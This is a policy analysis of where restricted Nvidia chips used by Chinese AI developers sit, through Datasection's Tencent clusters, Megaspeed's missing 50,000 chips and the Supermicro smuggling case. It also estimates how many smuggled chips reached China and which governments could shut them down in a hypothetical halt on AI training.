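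Tencent rents its chips from Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that worked mainly in data analytics and marketing until it moved into AI infrastructure. Wccftech cites a Financial Times report that Tencent has two three-year contracts with Datasection, worth more than $1.2 billion in total. Only the smaller contract is for a site in Japan. The figures below come from an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, except for the H100e figures, which are calculated at 2.5 H100e per chip.

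| | Osaka | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 B200s | 10,000 B300s at first |
| Capacity | 12,500 H100e | 25,000 H100e |
| Cost of the chips | $272 million | $521 million |
| Three-year contract | $406 million | $800 million |

Datasection has never confirmed that Tencent is the customer. It describes the user only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, and nearly all its AI revenue comes through a Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's learned the name from someone who heard it through business dealings in Japan. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. The Financial Times also named Tencent,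 so the identification is probably right.

The Osaka servers arrived in August 2025, and Datasection began booking revenue from its AI business the next month. In May 2026, after late deliveries, it expected to start up the Sydney cluster in July. Running at a third of peak speed, the Osaka chips could repeat the estimated K3 training run in under four weeks, and the first 10,000 Sydney chips could do it in about two weeks. Press reports don't establish whether Tencent uses either cluster for training.

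Datasection has the most control over shutting down the chips. Benzinga (2025) reports that it owns the Osaka chips and rents out computing. It manages its clusters with its own cloud software, which it runs with CUDO Ventures, a London company. Engineers in Tokyo or London could therefore presumably lock the customer out of both the Osaka and Sydney sites. The Sydney servers are in a building belonging to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, an Australian property trust, and Australian authorities could have the power there cut. Tencent can also stop its own jobs at any time, and Beijing can order it to.

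Datasection is unlikely to cut off this customer voluntarily, because it expects ¥79.9 billion of its ¥162.2 billion in sales for the year to March 2027 to come from continuing the existing relationship. A formal order from Tokyo would be much more effective than a request, and it would also bind the company's managers in their decisions about Sydney.

### Japan and Thailand as hosts

Japanese officials could probably find the Osaka cluster in an afternoon, because Datasection is a listed company and has announced its chip purchases, its sites and the intermediary that pays it. They would still have to ask Datasection or the intermediary who the end customer was. The Thai government can also shut off a building's electricity, but Kratsios's accusation gives it no operator, address or number of chips to work from.

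Some of that difference comes from the operator rather than the host state. Datasection also plans a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok, with no known link to Moonshot. Thai officials would find it about as easily as Japanese officials would find the one in Osaka.

There is little direct evidence on how well Thailand can inspect data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that the November rule has a separate provision on chip transfers to five countries, which include Thailand and Singapore but not Japan. The list suggests where US officials worry about diversion, but it is a weak measure of a government's ability to inspect, because Singapore has a very capable state.

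Japan's close ties to the United States should make it quick to help with a request from Washington. It might be slower to help Beijing, since it would probably want to consult Washington first. Japan's strong institutions could also cause delay, because Datasection could ask for a legal basis and compensation, and a Japanese court would take both requests seriously. Thai officials might face fewer legal obstacles once they knew where to go, but that is a guess.

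### Several hosts at once

Neither case shows how much of China's frontier training happens abroad, because developers seldom disclose where they train. Other leading Chinese companies may not depend on foreign sites. According to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a US official said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, China. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

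Still, the leases and allegations so far, including ByteDance's in Malaysia and Norway and INF Tech's in Indonesia, already involve six host states: Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and Australia. Suppose that Chinese companies ignored a halt and that each host had an 80% chance of acting within a day of a request from Beijing. If the six decided independently, the chance that all of them acted would be:

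0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Most of them would follow Washington's lead, so a US endorsement could persuade nearly all of them, and US opposition could lose most of them.

How much this matters depends on what Beijing is trying to stop. One host can usually interrupt a large training run (an 80% chance in this example), while stopping every copy of a finished model could take all six governments. But if Japan shut down a Tencent training run in Osaka, engineers could resume it in Sydney unless Australia or Datasection had also stopped the chips there.

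## Megaspeed and the chips missing from its data centres

A host state that agrees to shut down a cluster may fail if the chips are not at their recorded sites. This might have happened with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026. Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Both companies deny that the rest went to China. No court has ruled on this, and nobody has published an account of where the other 50,000 are.

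### How Megaspeed grew

*Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. 7Road spun it off five months after the first US chip controls and sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese citizen also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after that sale. A later Bloomberg caption (2026) counts the four days from Megaspeed's creation, but on either account Nvidia can't have had much of a track record to assess.

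C4ADS (2026), a US research institute, describes a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, it could have broken the licence rules just by buying the chips, even if they all stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China.

At the end of 2023, Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash. Over the next two years it imported hardware worth about 800 times that, and it has not explained where the money came from. A cloud company can borrow against its chips and its customers' contracts, as Aolani does, so the small cash balance proves little by itself.

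Megaspeed bought most of its Nvidia processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, the planned start date of a Biden-era permit system for Southeast Asia that President Trump later scrapped. An honest company would also have hurried to beat that deadline. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, was the first investigation to draw wide attention to the purchases, and put them at nearly $2 billion. Epoch AI names Aivres, which also supplies Aolani, as one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

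The servers went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. By far the largest of these was a Malaysian facility with 68.4 megawatts (MW) set aside for Megaspeed. It belonged to Bridge Data Centres, the Bain Capital company that also hosted ByteDance. Baxtel's data centre directory entry *MSFusion Johor Campus* lists another Megaspeed site in southern Malaysia with a power allocation of 300 MW. At many of the sites, Megaspeed rented its chips to Alibaba, which was legal at the time.

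### 136,000 imported, 86,000 catalogued

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) describes how Bloomberg got its figures. Bloomberg took the number of imports from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which cover at least $4.6 billion of hardware up to November 2025. The number of installed chips comes from Nvidia, whose staff visited Megaspeed's data centres and catalogued the servers. US officials received details of the inventory.

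136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the missing chips are B200s. The missing chips would then equal about 111,000 H100e, more than the 90,000 in ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. They would cost about $1.7 billion at manufacturers' prices. In a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days at a third of their peak speed. Epoch AI treats the diversion as an allegation, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

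The published numbers don't quite fit together. More than half of the imports, over 68,000 chips, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If that holds for the whole catalogue, about 80,000 of the 86,000 chips were older models, but the customs records include fewer than 68,000 older chips. Either Megaspeed had older chips that the customs count missed, or the two inventory figures come from different visits. If the customs count missed older chips, more than 60,000 Blackwells were absent from the data centres, and the gap is larger than 50,000.

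### Where the other chips could be

The simplest innocent explanation is storage. Fifty thousand chips would fill about 700 racks of the GB200 type, which a large warehouse could hold. Running them is harder:

50,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack × 120 kilowatts ≈ 83 MW

That is more than the capacity reserved for Megaspeed at its largest site. A company that rushed to buy servers before May 2025 could easily have received them before it had the power to run them. The New York Times reported that US workers found Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, which gives this explanation some support. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored amount matched the missing amount.

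Timing and double counting could also explain some of the gap. Another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, probably after Nvidia's main inspections. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries' customs records could list it as an import.

Storage is a less convincing explanation the longer the chips would have sat idle. Tencent's contract in Osaka works out at about $2,250 per chip per month. At that rate, Megaspeed would lose about $113 million in rent a month by leaving 50,000 B200s idle, or nearly $700 million over the half-year between the buying rush and Bloomberg's report. The loss would be smaller if some of the chips were older models. Megaspeed might have accepted the loss if it had no power available, but it would have had a strong reason to find some.

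The incriminating explanation is that the chips were diverted to China, which the gray-market markup would have made very profitable. Bloomberg also found a Mandarin-language investor presentation, circulated in 2024, in which Megaspeed claimed that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner stood in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither shows that any of the 50,000 chips reached China. The presentation also predates most of the purchases, so it can't describe where those chips went. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of an illegal transfer.

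Nvidia's replies changed over time. According to CryptoRank, Nvidia told CNBC in October 2025 that its visits had found "a small commercial cloud", although Megaspeed had 86,000 catalogued chips. In mid-November it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and promised another visit. By November 2026 it was saying that investigators had thoroughly examined and debunked the diversion claims. Nvidia hasn't published a count of the stored chips, which would settle much of the argument.

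Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. In a statement on 23 December 2025, it cited six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia, and said it might sue Bloomberg, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business, which it said were "not supported by verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026, citing CNBC).

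### The investigations and Nvidia's chief executive

The official American account is the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. The statement gives no findings from the inspection and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

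The November 2025 batch of Blackwells came five months after the "no sell" listing. This doesn't necessarily mean the listing was breached, since Nvidia sells most data centre chips through other companies, and servers that a partner had already bought could still arrive. But the listing does mean Nvidia was defending Megaspeed in public while refusing to sell to it.

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that it concerns possible false declarations connected to server purchases. Police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but later released her. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025.

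EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported on 7 December that both countries' investigations were still active and that neither had led to charges. Washington's blacklisting of Megaspeed in November was an administrative decision that didn't require a conviction.

The case drew far more attention in autumn 2026 because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang. On 29 October the New York Times reported that surveillance in the smuggling investigation had revealed a close relationship between the two, and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Singapore's government said its investigation of her did not concern espionage. Nvidia opened an inquiry after Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship, and said it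 had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised company secrets or national security. He resigned within days. By 12 November, senior Democrats in Congress had begun investigating the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Jensen Huang was back in his post by 4 December, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) noted in *No Red Flags*.

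Nvidia's visits are the main published evidence that Megaspeed's hardware was in place. Nvidia already had a commercial interest in the result, and its chief executive's relationship with Megaspeed's founder makes it even less independent as an inspector. But the relationship is not evidence that Nvidia's staff miscounted, and their catalogue was one of the two sources whose comparison revealed the missing chips.

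In November, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* relayed a larger allegation, that Huang had helped move 240,000 restricted chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. The allegation remains unproven and can't simply replace the figure of 50,000. Its total exceeds Bloomberg's count of all Megaspeed's imports by more than 100,000, and it concerns older chips, whereas the missing ones are thought to be mainly Blackwells.

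### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg found Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that one company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million). A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shipping either product to China has always required a US licence.

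Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, adds that Gigabyte would not name the rack's first buyer and that how it reached China is unclear. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nvidia said all its transactions had complied with the laws in force at the time, according to CFi.CN's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026).

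Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. At eight chips per server, the identified hardware comes to:

72 × 2.5 + 32 × 8 = 436 H100e, plus the GB200 server

That is about 0.4% of the 111,000 H100e missing from Megaspeed's sites. The rack's chips probably weren't among them, because Nvidia's partners began delivering GB300 racks in summer 2025, after Megaspeed had made most of its purchases, and Gigabyte is not one of Megaspeed's reported suppliers. The discovery is strong evidence that restricted Blackwells reached the site, and it makes the Shanghai connection harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about what happened to Megaspeed's own imports.

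### What a register would have shown

Suppose the United States and China agree to halt large AI clusters and use a register of chip sales to check compliance. The register lists Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Malaysian and Indonesian officials cut the power at every listed site and report that Megaspeed's chips have stopped, but they have stopped only about 86,000 of them. The order has not affected the other 50,000, whose location is unknown.

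If the missing chips are in a Malaysian warehouse, the mistake does no immediate harm, although somebody could install them elsewhere later. It matters much more if they are in China, because only Beijing could shut them down and the register would list them as Malaysia's responsibility. Washington would count them as switched off when they might be training a model.

Export controls do little to keep such a register current. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that the controls apply mainly at sale and shipment, and depend on later buyers to declare the end use honestly. Nanos and colleagues have seen the same kind of mismatch across the industry, with more chips leaving the supply chain than are reported installed in data centres outside China.

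A physical count also goes out of date. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 MW earmarked for Megaspeed. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) raised the question of what would happen to the servers that Nvidia had seen there a few months earlier. Zenlayer may have taken them over, or Megaspeed may have moved them. Since 68.4 MW could run roughly 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, the current location of a large share of the 86,000 catalogued chips is also publicly unknown, though there is no allegation that these chips went to China.

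A better register would match serial numbers to machines that inspectors had recently seen, and would record each change of tenant. Electricity meters are a useful check, because running 50,000 extra chips at the listed sites would draw tens of megawatts. Nvidia's planned location software might also help. Governments would have to set up these measures before an emergency. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years by late 2026, and have not said publicly whether they know where the chips are.

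The Shanghai rack suggests that the two governments could find such chips faster by matching Chinese loan filings to manufacturers' sales records. Chinese regulators had a loan filing with the rack's serial number and location, and Gigabyte knows who first bought it. Reporters partly traced the rack by combining the filing with a warranty database. Beijing could search its loan filings for Nvidia hardware within days, and Washington could press manufacturers for the matching sales records. But handing over the filings would also give US prosecutors a list of suspected smuggling cases, so Beijing would probably want a promise about how Washington would use them.

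## Smuggled chips already inside China

Nobody has shown that any of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In a larger case, involving servers built by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), US prosecutors allege that chips did reach China, and one defendant has pleaded guilty. That case accounts for half of the best-known count of smuggled chips in China.

### The Supermicro case

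In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

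The $2.5 billion is everything the intermediary bought, while the $510 million is a minimum for a few weeks. Prosecutors also allege that the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion got there. It converts the full amount to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, on the assumption that half were B200s. On the same basis, the $510 million comes to:

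510 ÷ 2,500 × 141,000 ≈ 29,000 H100e

The defendants allegedly tried to deceive Supermicro's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about where the servers were. Any inventory, including Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, may therefore be unreliable unless the inspectors saw the machines running.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial is now set for March 2027, according to Patel (*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and its internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, 2026). Taiwan has indicted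 nine people over forged export documents, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China, the number that matters most for an estimate.

### From known cases to a total

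Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers chips physically moved into China through the end of 2025 and leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch estimated the total twice, once from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and once from the chips on sale in China, and then combined the two results.

The first calculation, which Epoch AI calls the diversion side, starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s. Together, the cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that.

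Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and assumes that reporting in general is about 80% accurate. With the midpoint of each range, the sum is roughly:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

The ten smaller cases: ≈ 30,000

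Total: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggled compute, the true total is four times what they have found:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

In its own calculation, Epoch AI sampled every input at random many times and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple version is close enough to show which inputs affect the result most.

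Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate mostly on an analogy with estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

The table repeats the simple calculation at different detection rates. The last column combines each result with Epoch AI's separate resale estimate of 700,000 H100e, assuming a 60% weight on the diversion estimate.

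| Detection rate | Diversion side alone | Blended with resale estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e | 1,200,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e | 650,000 H100e |
| 40% | 380,000 H100e | 510,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e | 430,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 390,000 H100e |

So an assumption with very little direct evidence behind it can change the diversion estimate eightfold. The estimate also depends heavily on Megaspeed. At a 25% detection rate, it ranges from about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China to about 790,000 if all of them did.

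Another problem with applying one detection rate to all smuggling is that it may overstate the total. A rate of 25% implies about 460,000 H100e of undiscovered smuggling, or more than three further schemes as large as the whole Supermicro allegation. That is possible, but a scheme of that size involves billions of dollars, many employees and a supplier with compliance staff, so it is probably easier to find than a dealer with 50 chips. If so, and if large schemes account for most of the volume, the detection rate by volume is higher than 25%.

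US enforcement was weak while smugglers were moving most of these chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers made about $140 million on just three reported cases. BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million.

More cases have appeared since April. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the Supermicro conversion rate, that would be about 17,000 H100e. Adding this to the 660,000 would double-count any servers that reached China before 2026, because that estimate already allows for cases that had not yet been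 discovered.

### From dealers to a total

The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The evidence on dealers comes mainly from reporters who contacted them. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Some sellers had dozens of chips a month, while others described orders of 200 or 300, and one described an order of 2,000.

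For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. The rest go straight to their users. With the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is:

75 dealers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

Epoch AI's final figure for 2024 is higher, at 169,000 chips, partly because a few very large dealers pull up the average. For 2025, Epoch widens the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger dealers from April to July 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China in those months and that a single reseller sold almost $400 million of them.

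The estimate based on resale has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakness is uncertainty about the number of chips per dealer, where the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and different dealers may offer the same chips.

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The result has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure has less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and one large draw often pulls up the average.

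Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which looks a little overconfident. The lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate. That would be justified if their errors were independent, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale estimate, and both estimates rely on the same few newspapers. Epoch AI also writes that the total is almost certainly above 300,000, although its diversion interval starts at 180,000. A total of 200,000 or 250,000 H100e seems unlikely but far from impossible.

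### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to that figure, for a total of 452,000 H100e and a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
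|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 H100e | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate to get the first figure, assuming about a third of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk counted every chip from 2024 as a full H100e, so its total may be around 37,000 too high. Most of the difference for 2025 comes from the number of chips and how many were Blackwells.

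These estimates share inputs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and sales from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's 2024 work would affect all three. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

CNAS has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the simulations. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. That implies around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

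### Trade records

Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro conversion rate, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

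Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point to a much larger mismatch with Taiwan. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China.

Much of such a gap can arise without smuggling. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and later to China, China lists it as Taiwanese and Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia. Likewise, if a Malaysian-made server reaches China through Hong Kong, China could list it as Malaysian while Malaysia lists it as an export to Hong Kong. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence. Some AI servers were legal too, since Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Small differences also arise because importers often include freight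 and insurance in the value and exporters don't.

Prices are better evidence than the gap itself. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight recent Nvidia chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. Licensed H200 servers, which Washington made possible in January, could explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it, because Beijing was unenthusiastic about the H200.

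They put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwells, that would be:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 × 2.5 ≈ 550,000 H100e

Any cheaper or licensed servers in the $11 billion would reduce this figure.

Few physical seizures support the statistics. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million being shipped from one Asian country to another under a false customs declaration, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the gap Juniewicz found. Malaysia may also be a secondary route, because Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

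### What 1.5 gigawatts would mean

The highest recent figure is also from Nanos and colleagues, who wrote on 4 December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This figure measures the electricity the chips would need, so converting it to H100e depends on which chips they are. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and cooling. A B200 needs about 2 kW, if cooling adds a fifth to the rack's consumption.

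If all were H100s or H200s: 1.5 million kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.1 million H100e

If all were B200s: 1.5 million kW ÷ 2 kW × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

An even split of the power between the two generations gives about 1.5 million H100e.

That is more than twice Epoch AI's median, but it covers eleven more months. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's rate for 2025, the total by the end of November 2026 would have been about 1.1 million. Reaching 1.5 million would have required nearly twice that rate, which is plausible because smuggling roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025 and newer chips are more powerful. However, the prosecutions of 2026 may have slowed smuggling.

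The conversion fails if the 1.5 GW includes H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of these chips before Washington restricted them. At perhaps 0.8 kW each, they would need about 1.2 GW but provide only about 224,000 H100e. Nanos and colleagues present their figure as evidence of smuggling, so they presumably left out legal purchases, but they draw partly on private data that outsiders can't easily check. Epoch AI's 660,000 is still the better starting point for the end of 2025, and 1 million to 1.5 million is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

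These totals are for chips that entered China, and fewer are working there now. Some have burned out, and others may have left the country. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

### Who can stop these chips

Washington can't shut down a smuggled chip once it is running in China. Threatening to withhold repairs and technical support is a weak alternative, because Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled clusters anyway, according to ChinaTalk. Poor maintenance may wear down a cluster over months or years, but that is too slow to help in an emergency.

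CNAS proposes software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. If an owner could no longer prove this, US officials would have a lead on a missing chip and on whoever exported it, but they still wouldn't know which Chinese building the chip was in.

Because the smuggled chips are in China, Beijing can shut them down without asking a foreign government or operator. That makes them less of an obstacle to a Chinese halt than the chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia, if Chinese officials can find the smuggled ones.

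### Does Beijing know where they are?

Since resale is legal in China, dealers have little reason to hide from the police there. WireScreen reports that companies advertise access to such chips on their websites and in catalogues. The Chinese government could identify the main dealers in a few days, and American researchers have already done much of the work.

Some smuggled chips are in the government's own records. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. But the chips were listed within multimillion-dollar contracts for other things, so an official would have to read the contracts closely to find them. The 56 chips are also a tiny sample of the roughly 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates had entered China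 by the end of 2025.

Legal resale also means that nobody has to register a sale, so someone who knows a dealer may not know where that dealer's chips are now, especially after a second or third resale. The Chinese government publishes a total for national AI compute. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put it at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.36 million H100e, or about 1.8 million with smuggled chips included. The official figure falls between these two totals, so it doesn't show whether officials counted the smuggled chips.

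The more sites the chips are spread across, the harder the search would be. If the 466,000 chips sat in groups of 300, like the orders some dealers described, officials would have to find about 1,550 sites. If they sat in groups of 2,400, there would be about 190. One broker told reporters that he had arranged an order for 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance company, a type of business that inspectors would be unlikely to search first.

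Large sites are much easier to find. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, and state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid, so officials could list every data centre of that size from electricity records. The records wouldn't show which chips were inside. This hardly matters for a halt on all AI, because officials could close the building first and inspect the chips later. It matters more for a halt above a size threshold, since an owner could declare weaker Chinese chips and not mention the Blackwells.

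Three hundred H100s need only about 0.4 megawatts, roughly what a mid-sized office building uses, so such a search could easily miss them. They would take about three years to repeat the estimated training run for Kimi K3, so anyone enforcing a halt on training could safely ignore them. A group of 2,400 could do it in under five months and would be worth finding. A halt on running models is harder to enforce, because 300 H100s could hold around a dozen copies of K3.

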